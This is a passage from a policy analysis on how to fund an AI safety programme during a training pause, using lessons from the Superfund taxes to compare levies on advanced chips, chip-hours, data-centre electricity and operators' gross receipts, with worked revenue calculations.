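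Exemptions add to the work because the tax owed can depend on what a buyer does with a chemical. Some chemicals are exempt if they are used in fertiliser, animal feed or motor fuel. Companies file returns every quarter, and those that owe more than $2,500 a quarter must also make payments twice a month.

### Forecasts and receipts

*Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) reported that the two revived taxes had raised less than half of what the government forecast for fiscal 2024. The Treasury Department's final accounts for the year show somewhat higher receipts.

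| Tax | Forecast for fiscal 2024 | Receipts reported in April 2024 | Receipts in the final accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | $858 million | $732 million (15% below) | $778 million (9% below) |
| Chemicals | $1.69 billion | $473 million (72% below) | $627 million (63% below) |
| Both | $2.55 billion | $1.21 billion (53% below) | $1.41 billion (45% below) |

The April figures probably show money that the government collected in fiscal 2023, because the EPA spends each year's Superfund taxes in the following year. They can't cover all of fiscal 2024, which still had more than five months to run. The petroleum tax applied for only nine months of fiscal 2023, which might explain some of its shortfall, while the chemical tax applied for all twelve. In both sets of receipts, the petroleum tax missed its forecast modestly and the chemical tax missed by a wide margin.

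The EPA also overestimated receipts for fiscal 2025, forecasting $2.17 billion from the two taxes together. OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, a copy of the federal document that releases money to the programme, gives certified receipts of $1.61 billion for that year. That was 14 per cent more than in fiscal 2024, but 26 per cent below the estimate. The EPA's forecast of $1.70 billion, made after the year had begun, was only 5 per cent too high. The document doesn't divide the receipts between petroleum and chemicals, so it doesn't show whether the chemical tax has caught up.

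The forecast for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, was $1.75 billion from both taxes. No certified total for the year appears to be public yet.

### Why the chemical tax fell short

Officials told Bogardus and Borst that forecasts for new taxes are often wrong. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service expected its estimates to improve once the taxes had been in force for at least a year, and the EPA blamed limited information. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't explain why the chemical forecast was so much worse than the petroleum one, since both taxes had only recently been reinstated.

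One likely reason is that the forecasters knew much more about petroleum than about chemicals. They already had barrel counts from the oil spill tax. At the starting rate of 16.4 cents a barrel, the petroleum forecast of $858 million implies about 5.2 billion barrels, close to the 5 billion implied by the oil spill receipts. Nobody had paid the chemical tax since 1995, and the lower threshold for imports extended it to substances that the old tax did not cover. The forecasters may have assumed more taxable chemicals than there were, in which case part of the missing revenue was never owed.

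Industry groups pointed to the rules. Jennifer Gibson of the Alliance for Chemical Distribution said many of its members had struggled with complicated IRS standards that were not yet final. She suggested that some importers might have dropped certain products because the tax was too much trouble to calculate, but she knew of no member that had changed its business to avoid paying. The American Chemistry Council also said its members were having difficulty. Both groups represent companies that pay the tax, and the council was warning at the time that the tax would reduce American manufacturing.

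The difficulty of tracing chemicals in imports is well established. Taft described the missing rates in 2022, and the Congressional Research Service warned that importers might struggle to work out what they owed if they knew little about a substance's composition. It is much less clear how much revenue the problem cost, because none of these sources separates tax that importers failed to pay from tax that the forecasters wrongly expected. Chemical receipts rose by about a third between the April figures and the final accounts, which could mean that importers were gradually learning the rules or that imports had risen.

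Refunds also make the receipts harder to interpret. Companies can reclaim chemical tax on goods they export, and KPMG's *Critical October 31, 2025 deadline for Superfund excise tax export credits* (2025) warned that claims for the third quarter of 2022 were due three years later. The government may therefore keep less from a given year than it first collects. None of the officials or trade groups in Bogardus and Borst's report cited refunds as a reason for the shortfall.

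### What carries over to an AI levy

A levy on advanced chips would usefully resemble the petroleum tax, because a few companies sell most of the chips and ship them in whole units. Chips also arrive inside imported servers, much as taxed chemicals arrive inside imported substances. But the chips stay intact, so an importer can count them by opening the server or checking its parts list.

Computing would be harder to trace. A company in one country can buy answers from an AI model that runs in another, and no one can tell from an answer how many chip-hours it took to produce. A computing levy on imported AI services would therefore depend on records from foreign data centres, just as the chemical tax depends on records from foreign factories. A high default charge for missing records, like the 10 per cent charge on chemicals, would give suppliers a reason to provide them. The charge would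 need to be high enough that suppliers could never save money by withholding records.

Exemptions based on use would create further work. A government might want to exempt chips that only run existing models, but the same chip can often train new ones too. The seller might not know which use the buyer intends, and the buyer could change its plans after the tax is assessed.

Taxing exports raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that the government could not charge the harbour maintenance tax on exports, which the Treasury Department says cut the tax's revenue by about 30 per cent. The ruling casts doubt on the part of the oil spill tax that covers exported crude, and an American levy on chips sold abroad would probably face the same challenge.

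The choice of expiry date can matter more than the quality of the tax. At the end of 2025, refiners and importers owed two taxes on the same barrels. The oil spill tax expired because Congress did not extend it, while the Superfund petroleum tax continued because it had no expiry date. Bennett-Steele (2026) reports in *Lankford backs bill that would cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup* that a new bill to repeal the Superfund tax went to the Senate Finance Committee in February. Its opponents need Congress to pass a law, whereas opponents of the oil spill tax only had to wait. A levy that funds a training pause should therefore last until the pause legally ends, even if the pause runs longer than planned.

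A dedicated tax doesn't guarantee extra money either. Superfund's taxes were originally meant to add to the programme's regular budget. In 2024, according to the EPA, Congress cut that budget by $744.5 million, and the agency used tax receipts to restore its main programmes to their previous level. The cut equalled about 62 per cent of the tax money then available. A legislature could do the same with an AI safety fund by cutting the regular budgets of the agencies that test models. To prevent this, the law could release the levy's revenue only while regular funding stayed above a set amount, although a later legislature could change that rule.

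The rule that the EPA spends last year's receipts is more encouraging, because the agency knows how much tax money it has before the year starts. Susan Bodine, a former head of the EPA's waste office, told Bogardus and Borst that the programme was holding more money than it was spending. OpenOMB's document shows that it began fiscal 2026 with $1.2 billion in uncommitted tax receipts. A safety fund could use the same rule, but it would need other money for its first year.

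### Oil use was not supposed to stop

These taxes funded clean-up that did not require anyone to use less oil. Refineries kept buying crude, so the government could expect to tax a similar number of barrels each year. A training pause, by contrast, would directly reduce some of the activity that an AI levy might tax. The petroleum taxes are therefore a good guide to how to collect a levy, but not to how much it would raise during a pause.

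The taxes were also light. If oil sells for $60 a barrel, a tax of 18 cents is 0.3 per cent of the price, about the same share as a $100 levy on a $30,000 chip. Raising $10 billion from ten million chips would take a levy of $1,000 each, or 3.3 per cent, and buyers would save about ten times as much by avoiding it.

Chip sales might be 40 to 70 per cent lower during a research pause than they would be without one. Refiners and importers would have owed 27 cents a barrel in 2026, which would have raised about $1.3 billion on 5 billion barrels. If oil use had fallen by the same 40 to 70 per cent, that rate would have raised only $400 million to $800 million. The government would have needed to charge between 45 and 90 cents a barrel to raise the original amount.

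## A levy on advanced chip sales

Advanced chips are almost as easy to tax as barrels of oil. A government could charge the levy at any of several points between the factory and the data centre, and the point it chose would determine how many firms had to file returns and which chips went untaxed.

### From factory to data centre

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD plans the circuit, and a foundry, most often Taiwan's TSMC, makes it on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A packager adds protection and electrical connections, then tests the chip. A server maker builds the chips into servers, which a data-centre operator installs. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) points out that the designer, the foundry and the packager may all be in different countries.

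The table compares four possible tax points. The numbers of remitters are rough judgements, not counts.

| Tax point | Remitter | Likely number of remitters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry output | Foundry | About five | Few governments have an advanced foundry to tax |
| Designer's sale | Designer | Ten to twenty | Misses chips that designers keep for themselves |
| Import | Importer of the chip or server | Dozens to hundreds | Misses chips made at home |
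| First use | Data-centre operator | Hundreds | Most returns to check |

Taxing foundries would involve the fewest returns, but they charge far less for a wafer than the finished chips are worth, so a percentage levy on wafer sales would need a higher rate to raise the same amount. Other governments would also depend on Taiwan and South Korea to collect most of the money.

For the United States, taxing the designer's sale is more practical, because Nvidia and AMD are American companies. A levy on that sale could cover chips that go straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. Designers might respond by selling through foreign subsidiaries, so the law would have to make the parent company liable for the whole group's sales.

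An import levy would currently cover most of the chips that Americans use. The United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, according to the presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). But *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (The Straits Times) reports that TSMC is investing $265 billion in new American factories. Unless the government taxed chips from these factories at the same rate, the levy would cover a smaller share of chips as the factories opened.

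A first-use levy is due when an operator first uses a chip. It requires more tax returns than the other levies, but it applies regardless of who made the chip or how it arrived.

### Charging by chip, by speed or by price

Suppose an older chip costs $30,000 and has 15,000 units of processing performance, while a newer one costs $50,000 and has 50,000 units. A buyer who needs 150,000 units can buy ten older chips for $300,000 or three newer ones for $150,000. Each levy below collects $1,000 on an older chip.

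| Levy | One older chip | One newer chip | Ten older chips | Three newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a chip | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| $1 for every 15 units of performance | $1,000 | $3,333 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 3.33% of the price | $1,000 | $1,667 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The flat charge per chip is the easiest to collect, but also the easiest to reduce. Buyers can cut it by 70 per cent for the same computing by choosing faster chips, and designers could cut it further by joining two chips and selling them as one. The percentage levy also falls when computing gets cheaper, and sellers could lower it by cutting the chip's price and charging more for the software or networking equipment sold with it.

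Only the performance levy charges the same amount for the same computing power. It also reduces the fall in revenue during a pause. If buyers bought two-thirds fewer chips but each was 1.5 times as fast, receipts would fall by half instead of two-thirds. This advantage would disappear if faster chips led buyers to order even fewer.

A performance levy needs regular adjustment, because it takes 3.3 per cent of the older chip's price but 6.7 per cent of the newer one's. It should also be based on memory bandwidth as well as processing speed. Processing speed alone understates a chip's usefulness for inference, which continues during a training pause and often depends on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory.

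### The 15 per cent China arrangement and its successor

The United States has already claimed a share of some chip sales. In April 2025, it banned exports to China of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, the government announced in July that it would allow the sales, but it then delayed the export licences. It approved the licences in August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Trump had first asked Nvidia for 20 per cent. AMD also agreed to pay 15 per cent. One Wall Street research firm expected the deal to raise about $2 billion, which implies sales of about $13 billion.

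The Asset cites this fee as an example of how a tax on AI's inputs could work, but the fee's legal basis is weak. Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The companies could reply that they pay voluntarily, but the Tax Policy Center doubts that a payment is voluntary if a firm can't get an export licence without it.

The successor arrangement collects the money when chips enter the United States. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* explains that in January the government required China-bound chips to travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory. The chips incur a new 25 per cent import tariff on arrival.

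Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules out refunds of this tariff. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, describes the tariff as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. A court might therefore treat it as an export tax. Defenders could answer that it's an ordinary import duty on goods made in Taiwan.

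The arrangement would have been a poor source of income for a safety fund. In July 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales of licensed chips to China then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). A 25 per cent charge on those sales would be $600 million.

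On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping those chips to China. Its interim chief executive did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. The charge could raise revenue only if both governments allowed the sales and Nvidia was willing to make them.

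### A 25 per cent tariff with a very small base

The import tariff applies to chips from all countries, but only those within two narrow bands. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* gives the limits for processing performance and memory bandwidth.

| | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 GB/s |
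| Upper band | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 GB/s |

*Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the tariff covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip with a performance above 21,100 falls outside both bands, so the tariff misses the fastest chips. That makes sense for a measure aimed at chips bound for China, but a safety levy would need to cover them.

A chip within the bands is still exempt if the importer wants it for a US data centre with more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new AI load. Startups with annual revenue below $1 billion are also exempt, as are research, repairs, public-sector work and several other uses. According to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026. Hsiao attributes this to the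 data-centre exemption, although many of the units must also have fallen outside the performance bands.

A low levy on this much larger base could meet either target. At the same pace, imports would total about $286 billion a year, so a rate of 0.35 per cent would raise $1 billion and 3.5 per cent would raise $10 billion. If a research pause cut purchases by 40 to 70 per cent, raising $10 billion would take a rate of between 6 and 12 per cent. The rates needed would be somewhat higher than these, because the import figures probably include machines without advanced AI chips.

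The government has considered broadening the tariff. According to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026), the Commerce Department was due to update Trump on the data-centre chip market by 1 July but had not published an update by late August. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies producing in the United States would not pay the planned duties (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). The government had not announced the duties by 26 November.

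Chips and servers would also be exempt from most of the separate tariffs that the government proposed in November, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, although technology from China could face an extra duty of up to 10 per cent. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports that Taiwan has negotiated its own terms for the planned semiconductor tariffs, with no duty on chips within a quota and at most 15 per cent beyond it. A new levy that the United States treated as a tariff might be subject to that limit.

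The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposes ending the data-centre exemption. Stan reports its estimate that a 25 per cent tariff on data centres would cost the US economy $90 billion a year, eliminate 243,000 jobs, and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents the industry that would pay, and its estimate is for a rate about seven times what the higher target would require before a pause. But a pause would bring the necessary rate closer to 25 per cent, making the estimate more relevant.

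The president can quickly impose, change or remove these tariffs by proclamation. A safety levy would need an act of Congress, because a proclamation cannot reserve the money for a safety fund.

### Alberta's levy on hardware

The Canadian province of Alberta will start taxing data-centre hardware on 31 December 2026. Most places in North America that raise money from data centres use sales or property taxes on their equipment, according to the Government of Alberta's *Data centre levy engagement*. Alberta has no such taxes, so it created a levy for data centres with at least 75 MW of electricity capacity.

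The headline rate is 2 per cent, but operators pay much less than 2 per cent of what their hardware cost. Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud* sets out the formula:

levy = (45% of the cost of equipment under four years old + 15% of the cost of older equipment) × rate

The rate is between 1 and 2 per cent for centres that draw power from the provincial grid, depending on how much they draw. At 2 per cent, a centre owes $90 a year on a $10,000 server for the first three years and $30 a year after that. The total over five years is $330, or 3.3 per cent of the purchase price. A one-off charge of $1,000 on a $30,000 chip would be the same share of its price.

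The law adds together the capacity of related facilities, which makes it hard to avoid the threshold by splitting up a data centre. It also counts the full capacity of a shared building, so a firm using 10 MW in a 100 MW facility still owes the levy. Operators that generate their own electricity can avoid the levy more easily. In March, Western Standard's *Government of Alberta proposes legislation to apply actions from Budget 2026* reported on a bill to clarify that a centre using power from outside the grid could still qualify for a zero rate.

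Operators can deduct the levy from their provincial corporate income tax and carry unused credits forward for seven years. Once a company earns enough profit, the levy has no net effect on its tax bill, as Mondaq explained when Alberta announced the plan. A company that keeps making losses gets no refund and may lose the credit. The levy therefore raises money early but adds little in the long run if the operators become profitable. A levy with such a credit would provide very little net funding for AI safety, because each dollar a safety fund received could reduce ordinary tax revenue by a dollar.

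### Thresholds and imported servers

A performance threshold gives chip designers a reason to stop just below it. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Nvidia designed the H20 specifically to meet US limits on exports to China. A levy would create the same incentive on a smaller scale. If a $1,000 levy applied to chips with at least 15,000 units of performance, a designer could save its customers the whole charge by selling a chip with 14,900.

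A government can remove most of that incentive by charging for each unit of performance above a fairly low threshold. At $1 for every 15 units above 5,000, the levy on a chip with 15,000 units is $667, and cutting its performance to 14,900 saves only about $7. The law should also add up the performance of all the chips in a server, so that a buyer can't avoid the levy by using many small ones.

Officials still have to know which chips are powerful enough to tax. A US export rule from November 2026 puts the burden of proof on industry. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains that foundries and packagers must presume a chip is advanced if they make it with modern processes and it has enough transistors, unless an approved designer attests otherwise.

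The presumption has already affected more than data-centre chips. Exame reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including smartphone chips, while they applied for licences. A levy could use the same presumption with much less disruption, because the chips could still ship and the money would be refunded if the designer later showed that they were exempt.

A levy on loose chips alone would also miss chips imported inside servers. Foundries' chips go mainly to assembly companies, according to UDN, so importers often bring in finished servers. Such a levy would encourage companies to assemble more of them abroad. The US tariff avoids this by covering articles that contain a taxable chip, as the accounting firm EY (2026) explains. But a percentage charge on a whole server also taxes its memory, case and cooling equipment. A charge based on the chips' performance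 would avoid that.

### Chips that designers keep

Google and Amazon design AI chips and run many of them in their own data centres. They don't sell those chips, so a levy on designers' sales would miss them. The levy would also give companies that can afford to design their own chips an advantage over smaller rivals that have to buy from Nvidia.

A first-use levy would also cover chips that designers keep for themselves, much as the Superfund chemical tax covers chemicals that manufacturers use themselves. The designer could pay when it sold a chip or, if it kept the chip, when it installed it. If the levy were a percentage of the price, someone would have to estimate a price for each unsold chip, and the designer would argue for a low one. A levy based on performance would avoid this problem because it could be calculated from the chip's specifications alone.

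### Buying early and smuggling

A levy with an announced start date gives companies a reason to buy chips early, but the cost of storing them limits how much they would stockpile. If an idle chip loses 30 per cent of its value in a year, or about 2.5 per cent a month, a company avoiding a 3.3 per cent levy could store chips for only about six weeks before losing more than it saved. With a 25 per cent levy, it could store them for around ten months. The storage cost does not apply to chips that a company can install at once, because it earns money from them while avoiding the levy.

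A government can tax unsold and uninstalled chips on the day the levy starts, as excise taxes sometimes do with existing stocks of tobacco. Taxing chips when they are first used would also cover those still in storage. To cover chips that companies rush into service before the levy starts, the law could backdate it to the day it was announced. An expected capacity freeze might cause a much bigger rush than any levy, because companies would want to buy chips they could not get later.

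Smuggling is harder to measure. Estimates of how many advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 range from roughly ten thousand to several hundred thousand. If the world bought ten million chips a year, 300,000 smuggled chips would be 3 per cent of sales. Those smugglers were evading a ban, which creates a much stronger incentive to smuggle than a levy of a few per cent would.

Many smuggled chips also begin with a legal sale. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule* describes a dispute within the US government over companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Tax Policy Center warned that a charge only on sales to China would encourage firms to sell to a middleman who could resell the chips there. A levy on every sale by the designer would be collected before the middleman took delivery, whereas a levy on imports or first use would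 raise no revenue from the diverted chips.

A chip registry would help with both problems. Designers would report each chip's serial number and performance, and every owner would have to record its location, resale and destruction. If a chip went missing, the last registered owner would owe a charge large enough to make diversion unprofitable. Pause inspectors would need much the same records, so the levy would add little to the cost of keeping them.

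### Chips already installed

A levy on new chip sales would raise nothing from the millions of chips already in service when a training pause begins. Sales would also fall the most during a pause. A government could impose a one-off charge on every installed chip, but an annual fee would better suit a safety fund that has salaries to pay.

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An annual fee of $50 on each would raise $1 billion a year, and $500 would raise $10 billion. For a $30,000 chip, those fees are about 0.2 and 1.7 per cent of the purchase price. Alberta's levy falls between them, at 0.9 per cent a year for new equipment. Raising these amounts would require every country with a significant number of chips to take part.

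Alberta's formula already covers installed equipment, but it would work poorly during a long pause. An annual charge that starts at $90 falls to $30 from the year the equipment turns four. If companies bought almost nothing after the pause began, receipts would eventually fall by two-thirds even though all the chips were still running. Receipts from a flat annual fee would be steadier until owners retired their chips, though the fee might lead them to retire the oldest ones sooner.

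In the United States, a federal fee for owning a chip might count as a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A charge for using one would be legally safer. Owners of heavy lorries already pay an annual federal tax for using public roads, and for most the amount depends on the lorry's weight, not how far it travels. An annual fee on working AI chips could follow that model, with performance in place of weight. The fee would be the same for a chip that ran all year as for one that ran for a week, unless the government also measured each chip's hours of use.

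## A levy on data-centre computing

Measuring how many hours each chip runs would turn an annual ownership fee into a computing levy, because the bill could then depend on use. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, list computing power among the things American lawmakers have proposed to tax. The main data-centre drafts use proxies that are easier to observe, either the data centre's electricity use or its operator's revenue.

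### Measuring a chip-hour

A data centre's taxable chip-hours are the product of four numbers:

taxable chip-hours = chips installed × hours in the year × share of hours used × performance factor

The number of chips would come from the chip registry. The share of hours used is harder to define, because a customer may rent a chip and leave it idle, or a program may leave it waiting for data. The simplest rule is to count every hour in which a job or a customer has reserved the chip. Large data centres already keep these records, since their scheduling software tracks which chips are free. Counting calculations would measure the work more closely, but it would require readings from inside every chip, and owners of badly written software would pay less because their chips do fewer calculations per hour.

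The performance factor can be the chip's rating in H100-equivalents. Suppose a newer chip calculates three times as fast as Nvidia's H100 and moves data twice as fast. If the two measures count equally, the factor is 2.5. Using calculation speed alone gives a factor of 3, which raises the bill by a fifth. A regulator would have to publish one factor for each model of chip, or owners would choose whichever measure gave their chips the lowest factor.

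An operator could delete jobs from its logs, so tax officials would need a record that it can't easily edit, such as electricity meter readings. Suppose a data centre has 40,000 of the newer chips, each drawing 2 kilowatts (kW) in use and 0.5 kW when idle, including its share of servers and cooling. If the chips are in use 70 per cent of the time, the site draws 62 MW on average, or about 543 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. An operator that reported only 50 per cent use would have to explain why its meter showed 105 million kWh more than that level of use would require.

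This check is better at catching large lies than small ones, because some jobs draw less power than others on the same chip and hot weather increases the cooling load. Customers' invoices would help verify the hours of rented chips, but a company that runs its own models on its own chips doesn't invoice anyone.

### From chip count to yearly bill

The 40,000 chips count as 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the data centre has 876 million H100-equivalent hours available in a year. At 70 per cent utilisation, it uses 613 million of them. A government could charge the levy on either the hours available or the hours used.

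Epoch AI estimates that there are 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which makes about 175 billion hours available a year. A levy of 0.571 cents on each available hour would raise $1 billion. If the chips are in use 70 per cent of the time, a levy on hours used would have to be 0.815 cents an hour to raise the same amount.

| Share of hours used | Bill for hours used | Bill for hours available |
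|---|---|---|
| 90% | $6.43 million | $5.00 million |
| 70% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| 52.5% | $3.75 million | $5.00 million |

The $10 billion target would make every bill ten times as large. If the operator rents out its chips for $2 per H100-equivalent hour at 70 per cent use, its income is about $1.2 billion. The levy would take 0.4 per cent of that income at the lower target and 4 per cent at the higher one.

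The bottom row shows a research pause that frees a quarter of the hours in use. Receipts from hours used fall by a quarter until the operator finds other work for the chips, while receipts from hours available stay the same. Charging for hours available works like the $50 annual fee on installed chips, except that an owner pays only for the part of the year the chip is in service. Charging this way also removes the need to trust the logs, because an operator could lower its bill only by hiding chips.

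Owners would object to paying the levy on chips that the pause prevented them from using. A government might exempt chips that inspectors had sealed, but the safety fund would then lose revenue whenever inspectors sealed more.

### AI work, training and inference

Advanced chips can also forecast weather, simulate proteins and render films, so a levy limited to AI would have to separate those uses from AI. Some bills avoid this problem by grouping many kinds of computing together. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes a Senate permitting bill that sets rules for data centres with a demand of at least 20 MW. The bill treats AI training, inference, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining alike, and leaves out computers that merely support a factory or other business on the same site. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate,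 2026) would withdraw a tax break only from "AI data centers", so tax officials would have to decide which data centres those are.

A chip-hour levy could avoid the question by covering every hour on any chip above a performance threshold. A weather service would then pay too, but the law could exempt each owner's first million chip-hours, about a year's use of 114 H100s. At 0.571 cents per chip-hour, the exemption would save an owner $5,710, so a large company would gain little by splitting itself up to claim it repeatedly.

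Separating training from inference is harder. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Producing those attempts is inference, and the chips do much the same calculations as when they answer a customer's question. An operator could therefore log most of those hours as inference without lying about what the chips did. Inspectors would need to know whether anyone used the outputs to change a model.

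A funding levy would work better if it taxed training and inference at the same rate. A levy on training alone would lose much of its base as soon as a pause began. A lower rate for inference would give companies a financial reason to relabel training as inference, which is also how a company would try to hide forbidden training from inspectors. A government would also have less reason to discourage research with a higher rate, because the law would already forbid most of it during a research pause.

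### Taxing electricity

The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102), a U.S. House bill proposed by Representative Andrea Salinas, would tax data centres 1 cent for every kWh they use. It covers any facility that has a maximum power of more than 1 MW and mainly contains equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information. A bank's data centre would therefore pay the same rate as an AI company's. The data centre in the worked example would owe $5.4 million a year, slightly more than under the chip-hour levy at the lower target.

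Salinas projects that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At 1 cent per kWh, that implies taxable use of 176 billion kWh. Raising $10 billion from the same electricity would take a rate of 5.7 cents, which would increase power costs by about 70 per cent for an operator paying 8 cents per kWh before tax. The necessary rate could fall as the industry grows. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that supports taxing data centres, cites estimates that their electricity demand could double or triple by 2028. If taxable use doubled, Salinas's tax would raise about $3.5 billion.

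Her bill would divide the money equally among land conservation, affordable housing, highways, energy loan guarantees and Superfund, with none for AI safety. She projects that Superfund would receive $352 million a year, which is more than half of what its chemical tax raised in fiscal 2024.

The text imposes the tax "on each data center" without naming who must remit it. In a shared building, the landlord may pay the electricity bill while several tenants own the servers, so the law should specify which of them files the return. Splitting up a site to escape the tax would be a smaller problem, because the 40,000-chip data centre draws 80 MW when every chip is working and its owner would have to divide it into at least 80 separate facilities.

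Virginia already taxes data centres' electricity use. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, describes the tax as the first statewide one in the country tied specifically to that use. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.1 cents per kWh, with a cap of $600 million a year for two years. The tax covers electricity that operators generate themselves as well as power they buy, so they cannot avoid it by building their own gas turbines.

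At Virginia's rate, receipts reach the $600 million cap when data centres use about 55 billion kWh. If they used 70 billion kWh and then cut their use by a fifth, the state would still collect the full amount. A safety fund could get the same protection from a cap near its budget and a rate high enough to reach that cap even in a year of low electricity use.

The tax was part of a deal, close to what industry lobbyists had requested, that kept Virginia's sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment until 2035. The exemption costs the state about three times as much as the electricity tax can raise. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports that an earlier state Senate plan would have charged data centres a fee based on the capacity of their diesel generators. Backup generators have to be large enough to keep a site running in a power cut,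 so that fee would have worked more like a charge for hours available.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has also proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use. Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, quotes her principle that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay." A flat rate per kWh already achieves that. A rate that rose with size would charge big sites more per kWh, but it would need a rule like Alberta's that counts related facilities together. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* calls her plan light on specifics.

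Electricity is easier to measure than chip-hours because utilities already meter it for billing, but it is a poor measure of computing. If an H100 draws 1.4 kW including overheads, a tax of 1 cent a kWh costs its owner 1.4 cents per hour of work. The newer chip in the worked example draws 2 kW but does 2.5 times as much work, so the tax on the same computing is 0.8 cents. Operators in hot climates also pay more because cooling takes more power.

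This matters less for a levy that only needs to raise money. In a capacity freeze that limited megawatts, receipts from an electricity levy would stay level even if owners switched to more efficient chips. In a research pause that freed a quarter of the hours in use, the example data centre would use only 17 per cent less electricity, because its idle chips would still draw some power. Receipts would therefore fall less than under a levy on hours used, unless the operator switched the idle chips off completely.

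### Taxing operators' receipts

Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, wants to tax what data-centre operators earn. In August 2026, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* set out a low single-digit percentage tax on the gross receipts of American data centres, meaning an operator's total income from its services before costs.

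The operator is usually the firm that runs and maintains the data centre and can sell its services. If the owner leaves both jobs to another firm, that firm pays the tax. This definition identifies who must remit the tax more clearly than Salinas's bill does, although Public Citizen wants it to stop large technology companies from shifting the liability to outside owners and contractors.

The white paper excludes internet infrastructure and small local operators, unless those operators sell to a hyperscaler. It also excludes a small IT department that serves only its own company's workforce, if the company sells no AI, cloud or similar services. For all but the largest operators, the tax would fall by the percentage of their equipment that dates from before 2024. An operator with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 per cent less.

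Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), the draft leaves the rate undecided but would set a higher one for data centres that hyperscalers use. Senator Ruben Gallego's policy paper proposes a tax of 10 per cent of gross revenue. At that rate, raising $1 billion would require $10 billion of gross revenue, and raising $10 billion would require $100 billion. At 3 per cent, raising the same amounts would require about $33 billion and $333 billion.

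Wyden wants to use the money mainly to help people harmed by AI's effects on the economy. His staff asked for other suggestions, and Public Citizen included AI safety programmes in its reply.

### Putting a value on in-house computing

A hyperscaler that runs its own AI service in its own data centre pays itself nothing for the computing, so a simple receipts tax would miss that computing. Wyden's staff propose to tax it using "deemed minimum gross receipts", an estimate of what the data centre's services would be worth. It adds part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's running costs, then adds a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator pays tax on this amount or on its actual receipts, whichever is higher.

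Epoch AI's estimates for a one-gigawatt data centre, $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, show how the rule could work. Suppose the law counts a fifth of the building cost each year and adds a 15 per cent profit margin:

deemed receipts = ($7.6 billion + $0.9 billion) × 1.15 = about $9.8 billion

At 3 per cent, the operator owes about $293 million, even if it has no outside customers. Four such data centres would exceed the $1 billion target, and about 34 would raise $10 billion. Salinas's electricity tax would collect only $88 million from a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year.

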